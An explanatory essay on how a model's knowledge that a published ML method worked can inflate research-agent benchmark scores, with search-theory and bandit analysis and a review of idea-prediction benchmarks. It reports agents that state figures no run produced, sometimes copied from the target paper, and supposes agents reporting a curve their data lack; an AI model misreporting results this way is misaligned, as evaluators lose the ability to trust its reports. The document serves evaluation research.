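# Indirect leakage from knowing that a published machine learning method works

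## Remembering a paper and knowing that its method works

Indirect leakage is a problem in testing AI research agents, which are language models that carry out research with little human help. Evaluators often give these agents problems that human researchers have already solved, so that they can score the agents' answers against the published ones. A model may remember none of a publication's code or figures and still know that a certain method solved the problem. It can use that knowledge to decide where to search and when to persist, so its score may overstate its research judgment.

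Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster, made one of their gains with Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that turns a network's measured error into changes to its weights). *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) claims that it improves sample efficiency by more than 30 percent, which means that the network learns more from the same data. Suppose an agent with the same task cannot write a line of Muon's code but has read in passing that people switched to Muon and trained faster. It therefore starts with the optimizer and leaves the data and the network's architecture for later. When its first attempt at Muon fails, it looks for a bug instead of dropping the idea. A researcher working before Muon existed had no such grounds for either choice.

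### Agents, tasks and contamination

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, picks the next action within at least one stage of research.

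In a replication task, an agent is given a paper or its method and has to reproduce the results. The PaperBench benchmark grades agents on replicating whole machine learning papers, using rubrics that draw on the original authors' knowledge of the work. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) varies how much code the agent starts with, so the agent's task ranges from running existing code to writing the whole implementation.

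A rediscovery task gives the agent the research question, withholds the method and the result, and scores the agent against the published finding. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such tasks from papers on the behaviour of language models. They arranged each paper as a tree, with the broad question at the root, narrower questions below it and fully specified experiments at the leaves. They then chose a leaf that matched one of the paper's main results and gave the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and the evaluation criteria. They withheld the leaf itself because giving it to the agent would make the task a replication.

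In one of their tasks, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. The target is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the information comes at the start or the end and lowest when it comes in the middle. A language model breaks the agent's conclusion and the published one into single claims and compares them. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published claims that the agent found, and 100 is a perfect match.

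Whether a model's training data could have included the target depends partly on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, the data contains little or nothing. Wang and colleagues use approximate cutoffs of 1 June 2024 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5.

Contamination means that information about a test's answers reaches a model before or during the test, so that the score no longer measures what it is meant to. An older definition, in the survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), covers only exposure to benchmark data during training. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) tie the term to the purpose of the test, so that prior access counts as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. They compare two students who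 both score 92 percent on an exam and can't be told apart by their marks, although one reasoned through every question and the other had prior access to the answer key.

This definition matters for indirect leakage because it makes contamination depend on what an evaluator is measuring. The same knowledge can be harmless in a test of an agent's ability to program but invalidate a test of its ability to make discoveries.

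Angulo and colleagues also describe two ways a model can gain such knowledge even if nobody publishes the test. In the first, the training data includes the papers that the test's author used to write the questions. In the second, the event that settled a question happened before the training data ended. For example, a test might ask a model to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease, when the model has already read which gene it is.

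Hiding a paper from the agent does not prevent the model from remembering it. In the benchmark *Reconstruction* (2026), models try to recover a paper's idea from the earlier literature that the paper cites. The benchmark removes identifying labels from the references, excludes anything undated and never shows the model the paper itself. *Reconstruction* acknowledges that these precautions control what enters the prompt but do not limit what the model already stores in its weights.

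### What can leak

Knowledge of a target comes in degrees. The table runs from the most specific to the least, with the Muon case as the example.

| What leaks | In the Muon case | Work left for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The optimizer's source code | Fit it into the given training script and run it |
| Numbers | The size of the gain, or the settings that produced it | Write the optimizer, with the numbers as a check on whether it works properly |
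| A description of the method | The update rule in words or pseudocode | Turn the description into working code, debug it and tune it |
| The name and the fact that it worked | "Muon made training faster" | Work out what Muon does, then build and tune it |
| The general direction | A better optimizer brings a large gain | Choose or invent the optimizer, then build and tune it |
| The bare fact that a solution exists | Somebody trained this model faster | Decide where to look, find a method, then build and tune it |

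Recall covers code, numbers and any description that reproduces the paper's details. Directional knowledge is knowing that a technique, or a kind of technique, works on a problem, without recalling the details. Existence knowledge is knowing only that some solution exists.

A model that remembers a method's code will usually also know the method's name and direction, but it may not know that the method worked. Many optimizers have public code, and most of them never replaced the standard ones. A model could reproduce many of these without knowing which to try first. The report of success is separate information, and it may be more useful than the code to an agent with a limited budget.

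Published numbers help the agent check its work in the Muon case, but in a rediscovery task they may be the answer. Ding and colleagues describe agents that report a figure no run produced, sometimes copying it from the paper they were supposed to reproduce. A grader who reads only the final write-up will accept that figure. If runs are logged with a fixed random seed, the evaluator can catch it by comparing the report with the output file.

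Evaluators sometimes give an agent a description of a method as a hint. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) made 19 tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. In each task, the agent starts from the previous record's training script, and the evaluator can add hints about the next record that range from pseudocode to text in the style of a paper. The reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints. Agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but the result shows that a method can be hard to implement even from a detailed description.

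A model can gain directional knowledge from text that shares no wording with the target. *DCR* (2025), a paper on measuring contamination, gives an example in which a test contains the sentence that Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States, and the training data contains the sentence that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. A model can infer the first from the second without having seen the test sentence. Similarly, a model can learn which optimizer proved successful from a later paper that lists Muon among its methods without explaining how Muon works.

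An agent with web access can also pick up directional knowledge during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes pages that state the answer from pages that only give its context, such as the article the question's author worked from. Such context can narrow the search considerably and let the agent skip reasoning that the test was meant to measure.

The argument that it helps to know a problem has an answer is much older than language models. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener considered what the United States had given away about the atomic bomb. He thought the one secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built at all. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is, he wrote, "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".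 He compared this to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it is not gibberish. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a measurement, but it is plausible that someone who is sure an answer exists will keep going after failures that would make other people stop.

Benchmarks can hardly avoid revealing that an improvement exists. Each script in Zhao and colleagues' tasks has a faster successor, and an agent that understands the set-up can infer this before it runs anything.

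### What a score can support

A high score on a solved problem might support the claim that the agent can implement a method, that is, turn an idea into working code and obtain the result. It might support the stronger claim that the agent can find a method or fact that nobody gave it. Or it might support the claim that the agent can judge what is worth trying before it spends time and computing power on experiments.

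Knowing that a method works does little to weaken the claim that an agent can implement it. An agent that knows Muon works must still write the optimizer, and getting it running shows that it can program and debug. Wang and colleagues defend rediscovery tasks on these grounds, arguing that even a model that saw the source paper in training must write correct code, run it and draw conclusions from the actual output. Confidence in the method does help with debugging, though. If a run goes badly, an agent that knows Muon works will look for a fault in its code. Without that knowledge, it would also have to consider that the idea itself is bad.

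In practice, AI agents do seem able to implement methods well without being good at finding new ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran coding agents on the speedrun with little supervision, found them very good at searching over optimizers, sweeping through settings and combining known methods. The same agents struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. This is one company's experience with one contest, but it means that a strong record of implementing methods is weak evidence of an ability to find new ones.

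The defence by Wang and colleagues is much less reassuring for the claim about finding, and their error analysis suggests why. Their agents failed more often in planning the research and forming conclusions than in coding and running the experiments. In one task, on racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers had removed every racial indicator from the clinical notes, put back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents skipped the removal and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Two of the four agents scored zero and none scored above 34.2. If agents lose most of their points in planning, then knowledge that supplies part of the plan could raise a score more than help with the code would.

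The example also shows a limit of directional knowledge, which helps most when the experiment follows naturally from the finding. A model may have learned that researchers found racial bias in such predictions, but not that the experiment depends on stripping the notes first.

The U-shaped curve is one such case. The best average score any agent reached on this task was 91.7, among the highest in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to a clear and direct procedure. They may be right, but prior knowledge of the dip in the middle could produce the same score. A model that had already read about the dip would know to vary the position of the information, would expect the dip and would recognise it in noisy data.

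This leakage weakens the claim about judgment most, because judgment means choosing before the results are known. The agent in the Muon case chose well when it began with the optimizer, but it knew how the experiment had turned out for others, so it could have made that choice without understanding why the optimizer would work. The more careful benchmark designers limit their claims accordingly. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), which asks agents to draw scientific claims from data without seeing the original conclusions, guarantees only that those conclusions never entered the agent's workspace. It cannot show that the underlying model never read the related papers, and it does not treat a high score as evidence of a real first discovery.

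A serious objection to calling any of this leakage is that every competent researcher has such knowledge. Graduate students spend years learning which methods worked on which problems, and an engineer who tried Muon first would be well informed. An agent without that background would be a poor model of a researcher, and nobody intends to deploy one. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research taste of models with that of human researchers, partly takes this view. Four of its six models may have seen some of the 2026 papers that serve as its reference. It includes these models deliberately, on the grounds that a test of taste should use the models that current AI research systems use, and it adds two older models whose training data ends before 2026.

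An agent doing practical work is right to use its knowledge that a published method works. But a score that depends on this knowledge does not predict success on problems where nobody yet knows the answer.

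## How knowing what works shortens a search

A researcher with many ideas and little time faces a problem similar to one mathematicians have long studied, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes and a searcher opens them one at a time, trying to find it as quickly as possible. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a version in which some boxes take longer to search than others and a search can miss the object even when it is in the box.

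In research, each box is a candidate idea, and opening it means writing the code and running the experiment. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives the ideas before it runs anything. Directional knowledge changes the prior. This can save most of the work, even though it doesn't make the agent a better programmer or reduce the resources each experiment takes.

### Fewer trials

Suppose an agent has 32 ideas for training a model faster, exactly one of them works, and a single experiment shows whether an idea works. If the agent has no reason to prefer any of them, it can only test them one at a time in an arbitrary order. The working idea is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the agent needs (1 + 2 + … + 32)/32 = 16.5 trials on average. For n ideas, the average is (n + 1)/2.

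Now suppose the agent has read that a new optimizer solved the problem, and only four of its ideas are optimizers. It can ignore the other 28, so it needs 2.5 trials on average.

Information theory measures this kind of knowledge in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether the working idea is in the top half of the list. Each bit halves the list, and three halvings reduce 32 ideas to four, so the agent's knowledge amounts to 3 bits.

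Entropy is the uncertainty that remains. If the ideas have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

For n equally likely ideas, the entropy is log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for 32 ideas and 2 bits for 4. An agent certain of the answer has an entropy of zero.

| Ideas left | Entropy | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 bits | 16.5 |
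| 16 | 4 bits | 8.5 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

The early bits of information save the most trials. In this example, learning that the answer is an optimizer saves 14 trials, and learning which optimizer saves only another 1.5. A vague memory that "a better optimizer did it" therefore saves about 90 percent as many trials as remembering the optimizer's name.

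Knowledge of this kind rarely rules anything out completely. Suppose instead that the agent gives the four optimizers 90 percent of the probability and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over the remaining 28 ideas. It should still test the optimizers first. If the answer is among them, the agent needs 2.5 trials on average. If not, it tests all four and then works through the rest, which takes 18.5 trials on average, only two more than the 16.5 it would have needed without the lead. The overall average is 4.1 trials.

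Experiments also differ in how long they take. Lidbetter gives the best rule for this case, which the mathematician David Blackwell found in the 1960s. At each step, the searcher opens the box with the highest value of p × q / t, where p is the current probability that the object is in the box, q is the chance that a search finds it if it is there, and t is the time the search takes.

Suppose a new optimizer takes ten days to build and test, a change to the learning rate takes one day, and the two tests are equally reliable. An agent that thinks the optimizer has a 5 percent chance of working and the learning rate change a 2 percent chance should start with the learning rate, which offers 2 percentage points per day compared with 0.5 for the optimizer. If the agent has read that the optimizer worked and raises its chance to 60 percent, the optimizer offers 6 points per day and should come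 first. The agent is only following its prior when it starts with the optimizer, though an evaluator may see a bold choice of a slow and difficult idea.

### Entropy and regret

Box search ends with the first success, but in many tasks an agent keeps choosing what to run and gets a better or worse result each time. The usual model for this is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent does not know the average reward of each option. The agent's regret is the reward it would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus the reward it earned.

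Thompson sampling is a simple strategy for such problems that dates from 1933. The agent keeps track of how probable it is that each option is the best one. In each round it picks an option at random according to these probabilities, looks at the result and updates them. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that

expected regret after T rounds ≤ √(Γ × H × T)

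Here T is the number of rounds, and H is the entropy of the agent's prior about which option is best. Γ is an upper bound on what Russo and Van Roy call the information ratio, which for any one round is the square of the expected regret divided by the information the agent expects to gain about the best option. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret incurred for each bit of information. The theorem assumes a finite number of options and rewards that all lie within a range of 1, for example between 0 and 1.

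The proof depends on the fact that an agent cannot learn more about the best option than it was missing at the start. The regret in a round equals the square root of the product of the information ratio and the information gained, so if the ratio is low, a round with high regret must also provide a lot of information. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a total regret of at most √(Γ × T × total information). The total information cannot exceed H, so the total regret is at most √(Γ × T × H).

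If the result for one option reveals nothing about the others, Γ is at most half the number of options. Russo and Van Roy use natural logarithms, so each bit of entropy counts as 0.693. For 32 equally likely options and 1,000 rounds, the bound is √(16 × 3.47 × 1,000), or about 235. For an agent that has narrowed the options to four, it is √(2 × 1.39 × 1,000), or about 53. If the agent leaves 10 percent of the probability on the other 28 options, the entropy is 2.75 bits and the bound is about 175, much higher than 53, partly because Γ is still calculated for all 32 options.

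These are all upper bounds. Actual regret may be far lower, so the gap between 235 and 53 does not measure how much the knowledge saves. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound for agents that gather at least a minimum amount of information about the problem. This bound also grows with the square root of the entropy, and it differs from Russo and Van Roy's bound by a factor that depends only weakly on the number of options. The link between entropy and regret is therefore not just a by-product of one proof.

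Shufaro and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a task over many rounds, incurring regret along the way. They ask how many bits of information a newcomer to the same task needs from an outside source to catch up without incurring the same regret. A model that has read about Muon is in the newcomer's position, since other people have already run the failed experiments.

A low entropy shows that an agent is confident, but the agent may be confident in the wrong option. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) works out the effect on regret in a special case. If p is the prior probability that the agent gives to the truth, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to √((1 − p)T) when the prior is good and √(T/p) when it is poor. The first expression is about 0.22√T when p is 95 percent, and the second is about 4.5√T when p is 5 percent, which is twenty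 times as much. The comparison is rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

### Persisting through failures

A single experiment seldom settles whether an idea works. The code may have a bug, or the settings may be wrong. Suppose a good idea fails in 70 percent of first implementations and a bad idea always fails. An agent writes three independent implementations of the same idea, and all three fail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the idea is good after all:

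P(good after three failures) = p × 0.7³ / (p × 0.7³ + (1 − p) × 1)

The 1 at the end is there because a bad idea is certain to fail three times, and 0.7³ is 0.343. For an agent with a prior of 5 percent, the result is

0.05 × 0.343 / (0.05 × 0.343 + 0.95) = 0.0172 / 0.9672 ≈ 2 percent

For an agent with a prior of 95 percent, it is

0.95 × 0.343 / (0.95 × 0.343 + 0.05) = 0.3259 / 0.3759 ≈ 87 percent

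Both agents saw the same failures and reasoned correctly. Each failure multiplied the odds that the idea was good by 0.7. The confident agent started with odds of 19 to 1 in favour, and after three failures they were still about 6.5 to 1.

Whether to try an idea again depends on what else the agent could do with its time. Suppose there are 20 ideas, exactly one is good, and every attempt takes the same time. An uninformed agent gives each idea a 5 percent chance of being the good one. After three failures with one idea, that chance falls to 1.8 percent. Since an attempt at the good idea succeeds 30 percent of the time, a fourth attempt has about a 0.5 percent chance of success. An attempt at any untouched idea has a chance of about 1.6 percent, so the agent should switch, and should have done so after the first failure.

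An informed agent assigns 95 percent probability to one idea and divides the other 5 percent among the remaining 19. After three failures, its next attempt at the favourite still has a 26 percent chance of success, while an attempt at any other idea has about 0.2 percent. Under the rule Lidbetter gives, it should stay with the favourite until the favourite has failed 17 times. If such favourites are good 95 percent of the time, the informed agent needs about 7 attempts on average, while the uninformed agent needs about 57.

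A short list also saves more attempts when the right idea can fail on a given try. If each attempt at the right idea succeeds with probability q, finding it among n equally likely ideas takes an average of n/q − (n − 1)/2 attempts. When q is 30 percent, that is about 91 attempts for 32 ideas and 12 for four. Narrowing the list from 32 to four therefore saves about 79 attempts, compared with 14 if the right idea always worked the first time.

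Both agents do what their information justifies. The uninformed agent drops the right idea after a single try, while the agent that knows the idea works continues through a dozen failures and reaches the published answer. An evaluator reading their logs could easily conclude that the persistent agent has better research judgment. If the task gives credit only for reaching the target, it penalises the uninformed agent for a sensible decision.

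The 70 percent figure is an assumption, and real failures are often not independent. An agent that hits the same bug three times learns no more than it did from the first failure. In that case, the two estimates fall only to about 4 and 93 percent. The informed agent still has good reason to continue, but it should look for a different explanation of the failure instead of running similar code again.

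### Reading noisy results

Training runs vary by chance, so a bad idea can look good in a single run. Suppose a good idea beats the baseline in 60 percent of runs and a bad idea does so in 20 percent. An agent that tests 32 ideas once each, only one of which works, can expect about seven promising results, each with less than a one in ten chance of coming from the idea that works. It has to repeat many of the runs to identify that idea. An agent that tests only the four optimizers can expect one or two promising results, each with an even chance of being real.

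The prior also affects how an agent should read a single run. For an uninformed agent with a prior of 5 percent, an encouraging result raises the probability that the idea is good to only 14 percent. For an informed agent with a prior of 95 percent, a discouraging result lowers it to only 90 percent. The informed agent should therefore be more confident in the idea after a bad run than the uninformed agent should be after a good one.

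Such confidence can also mislead. In the rediscovery task about long inputs, an agent that has read about the dip in the middle may report a dip that its own data do not show. A grader who checks the conclusion against the published paper but not the data would mark it correct.

### Knowing that an answer exists

The examples so far assumed that one of the ideas works, but a researcher on an open problem can't be sure of that. *Diminishing Hopes*, a puzzle on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, shows how this changes the search. A document has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. The solution adds two imaginary drawers that nobody can open, to represent the 20 percent chance that the document is not in the desk. After n empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls from 80 percent at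 the start to two thirds after four drawers and one third after seven.

Meanwhile, the chance that the next drawer contains the document rises from one in ten to one in three. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) point out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that this is counterintuitive, because the next step looks better while the search as a whole looks worse. Someone who knows that the document is in the desk doesn't face this conflict, because after seven empty drawers it must be in the eighth.

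Knowing that a working idea exists matters more when an attempt at the right idea can fail. Take the 20 ideas again, with a 30 percent chance that any attempt at the right one succeeds, but suppose the agent thinks it only 50 percent likely that any of them works. After five failed attempts at each idea, that probability falls to 14 percent, and the next attempt has about a 0.2 percent chance of success. Eventually the chance becomes too small to justify another attempt, and the agent should give up. If the agent instead knows that one of the ideas works, its probabilities return to their starting values after each full round of failures. The next attempt again has a 1.5 percent chance of success, so if the search was worth starting, it is still worth continuing.

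In some models, searchers have no reason to stop even when they are unsure that a solution exists. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who can invest in several different projects, only one of which might succeed. Once the search starts, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. In such a case, knowing that a solution exists could still affect whether anyone starts.

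Knowing how good the best option is can help even more. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) considers an agent that knows the average reward of the best option and a minimum gap between it and the others, but not which option it is. The agent's regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. Without such knowledge, there are priors for which every strategy's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. A plausible reason for the difference is that the informed agent can recognise the best option and stop looking. Similarly, in the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent that has seen a later record time has the advantage of knowing how much improvement is possible.

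The best-known story about existence knowledge is about the mathematician George Dantzig. In 1939, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he arrived late to a class taught by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and saw two problems on the blackboard. According to *George B. Dantzig*, Cottle's (2024) memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he took them for homework and solved them. In an interview that Strick quotes, Dantzig recalled apologising to Neyman for taking so long, because the problems "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". Some weeks later Neyman told him that both had been unsolved problems in statistics.

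Dantzig, who mistook open problems for homework, had no hint about how to solve them. He believed that solutions existed and that a student could find them within days, so he had little reason to take his early difficulties as a sign that the problems were beyond him. But he was also an exceptional mathematician, and he might have solved them even if he had known they were open. Cases in which a student made the same mistake and failed are also less likely to be reported. His case illustrates how knowing that a solution exists could help, but it cannot show how large the effect is.

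### When the saving is small

Knowing which direction works saves little when there are few candidates. With two equally likely ideas and a reliable test, knowing the right one saves half a trial on average. Such knowledge therefore does little to shorten the search when a task lists a handful of methods and asks the agent to compare them, although it can still help the agent interpret the results.

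Knowing that a method works also saves little time if tests are quick. Cutting the average from 16.5 tests to 2.5 saves two weeks if each test takes a day, but only 28 minutes if each takes two minutes. If an agent can run all 32 tests at once, the knowledge saves computing power but hardly any time. It helps most when training runs are long and the agent's budget allows only a few attempts.

Finally, choosing the idea may be a small part of the job. Suppose an agent can screen each idea in an hour but needs 200 hours to build a working system from the one that works. Narrowing 32 ideas to four cuts the average total by about 6 percent, from 216.5 hours to 202.5. An agent that cannot build the system, as often happened in the speedrun experiments of 2025, gains little from knowing which idea to try first.

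## Can models tell which of two ML ideas will win?

Directional knowledge shortens a search only if the model favours ideas that work. Researchers can test this by describing two ideas to a model and asking which performed better. A model's prior-only baseline is its score on this task without running experiments or seeing data.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge the soundness of individual machine learning proposals and found a widespread bias towards optimism. Asking a model to compare two ideas has an advantage over asking it to judge one, because a model that rates both ideas highly still has to choose between them.

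### Pairs from published papers

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first benchmark for predicting which of two ML ideas will work better. In one example, the model must predict which of two jailbreaking methods succeeds more often. Jailbreaking means getting a language model to ignore its safety training.

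The researchers collected papers from leading AI conferences and used a language model to pick out the competing ideas and their scores, mostly from the results tables. The model then summarised each idea without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so the summary of each rival method drew on the paper that introduced that method.

Wen and colleagues paired two ideas only if the same paper had compared them, because different papers may use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Students checked the test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels fell from 11 to 2.5 percent.

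Wen and colleagues split the training and test pairs at 1 June 2024, which they give as the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The 6,000 training pairs come from before that date, and each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one idea published after it. The other idea may be much older, so GPT-4.1's training data could include many papers that discuss that idea's results.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the training pairs and their outcomes. They also gave it an agent that finds and summarises related papers from before the cutoff. Fine-tuning raised its score from about 51 percent to 77 percent.

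The related papers did not always help. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0 percent with no papers, 38.8 percent with abstracts and 53.0 percent with summaries of the full texts. Abstracts alone pushed the model towards older ideas. An abstract usually reports that a method worked but leaves out most of the comparisons, so knowing only that a method worked may have misled the model.

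### What a guesser would score

Language models often change their answer when the two ideas swap places. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, the score a model would get by guessing depends on how it guesses.

| How the model answers | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Picks an idea at random and sticks to it when the order changes | 50% |
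| Guesses afresh each time | 25% (½ × ½) |
| Always picks whichever idea comes first | 0% |

Wen and colleagues write that models without fine-tuning did no better than random guessing, but this holds only if the guesser sticks to its first guess. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25 percent.

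If a model changes its mind about a pair, one of its two answers is still right. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore

ordinary accuracy = score + ½ × share of pairs with inconsistent answers

GPT-4.1 scored 51.4 percent before fine-tuning, so it could have changed its answer with the order of the ideas on up to 48.6 percent of the pairs. Its ordinary accuracy was between 51.4 and 75.7 percent before fine-tuning and between 77.0 and 88.5 percent after. Fine-tuning may have taught the model a great deal about which ideas win, or it may mainly have taught the model to give the same answer in both orders. In the second case, GPT-4.1 already had useful knowledge of which ideas win that its original score didn't reflect.

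### Experts and shortcuts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to predict the outcomes of 45 test pairs. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs. The fine-tuned system scored 64.4 percent.

These percentages correspond to 22 and 29 pairs, a difference of seven. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 35 to 63 percent for the experts and 50 to 77 percent for the system, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the experts' score to 60.0 percent, or 27 pairs, but this overstates their accuracy because Wen and colleagues chose the best experts by their results on the same pairs.

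A system could also do well by recognising the newer idea and choosing it, without judging either idea. Papers usually report that a new method beats older ones, so any test built from published work is biased towards newer ideas. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won, pairs where the older one won, and pairs whose ideas appeared within three months of each other. The system did about equally well on all three.

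The model was slightly more likely to pick ideas with longer descriptions. Wen and colleagues also tested whether prestige affected its choices by adding the names of ten famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

They then had a language model suggest other features that might explain the system's choices, such as more complex mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system chose correctly 81.3 percent of the time when the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5 percent when it was more prominent in the losing one. Such features seem to influence the system, but it still chooses correctly most of the time when they are more prominent in the losing idea.

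None of these checks would detect directional knowledge. A model exposed to reports that a certain family of methods was doing well could pick the winner regardless of how long the idea's description was or which laboratory was named.

### Recent knowledge or general ability

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older model whose training data ends in September 2021, in the same way. Its score rose only from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. If the 6,000 training pairs had supplied everything the task requires, the two models should have gained about equally. GPT-4.1 must have had some advantage before fine-tuning, and an obvious candidate is the nearly three more years of AI papers in its training data.

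But GPT-4.1 is also a much more capable model, so it would probably understand a technical description better and learn more from the training pairs even if both models had been pretrained on the same papers. Wen and colleagues suspect that general reasoning and recent knowledge both contributed, but their experiment cannot separate the two. Separating them would require models of similar ability with different knowledge cutoffs.

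Mule and colleagues made a slightly closer comparison by fine-tuning two models of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on the same pairs. Qwen3-8B reached 77.1 percent and Llama 3.1 reached 56.5 percent. Llama's training data ends in December 2023. Qwen3 came out in 2025 and has no officially documented cutoff, but its training data probably includes later papers. But the models differ in many other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of recent knowledge either.

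### Ideas that nobody had published

In a harder test, Wen and colleagues ran the fine-tuned system on 35 ideas whose results had never appeared online. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which an AI agent and human experts each proposed about half. All were new ways of prompting language models, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Pairing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs. The system picked the winner in 21 of them (63.6 percent).

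Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 21/33, n is 33 and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The result is 0.622 ± 0.156, or about 47 to 78 percent. Random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 pairs right about 8 percent of the time. It would take about 100 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 63.6 percent from 50 percent.

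The interval also barely includes the 77 percent that the system scored on published ideas. The system may therefore have done just as well when the outcomes were unpublished, or it may have been guessing.

Another difficulty is that every pair compares a new idea with its baseline. If 20 of the 33 new ideas had failed, for example, a system that always chose the baseline would have scored 61 percent without judging any of the ideas.

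Even a large test on unpublished ideas would control for only part of a model's directional knowledge. The model could not have read how these ideas turned out, but it could have read dozens of papers about similar prompting methods. A good score would show that such knowledge carries over to new cases, but not whether it amounts to research taste.

### Pairs from leaderboards

Mule and colleagues built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark results. They stripped the names, dates and results from the descriptions and asked models which idea did better on a particular benchmark. On the 869 test pairs, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20.1 to 77.1 percent. GPT-5, a much larger model that they did not fine-tune, scored 61.1 percent.

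They split this dataset by idea instead of by date. No idea appears in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same years. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't expose the model to the test ideas, though the model may already have read about them in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

Mule and colleagues argue that such leakage is unlikely to explain their results, because the correct answer depends on how two ideas compare on one benchmark, and a model would have to store a huge number of these comparisons. This is a good argument against recall but a weak one against directional knowledge. A leaderboard with 20 ideas has 190 pairs, but a model could answer all of them from 20 rough estimates of how strong each idea is.

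They also point out that the small models did badly before fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the models had already learned the answers. But the scoring rule makes this hard to judge, because a model that always picks the first idea scores zero regardless of what it has learned. Qwen3-8B scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often favoured one position.

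Dates may have leaked as well. In the test set, the newer idea won in 55 percent of the pairs and the older one in 21 percent. In the other 24 percent, both ideas were from the same year. A model that always chose the newer idea, and guessed when the years were the same, would score 67 percent, which is higher than GPT-5's score.

The descriptions contain no dates, but a reader who knows the field can often tell whether a method dates from 2016 or 2023. One fine-tuned variant's written justifications sometimes included the claim that an idea was more recent. The variant that scored 77.1 percent was right on 84.9 percent of pairs when the newer idea won and 69.7 percent when the older one did. Always picking the newer idea would have scored zero on the second group, so the variant learned more than that rule, but some of its success probably comes from recognising when a method was published.

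Mule and colleagues also tested models on 705 pairs of ideas with results reported in 2024 or later, from fields outside NLP such as speech synthesis. The model that had scored 77.1 percent fell to 45.7 percent, while the best variant reached 49.1 percent and GPT-5 reached 46.0 percent. These scores are well above the 25 percent expected from guessing afresh each time, but below the 50 percent expected from guessing once per pair and keeping that answer. Because both the field and the period changed, the test cannot show how much of the drop came from losing prior knowledge. GPT-5's training data runs to September 2024, so it could have included some of the results.

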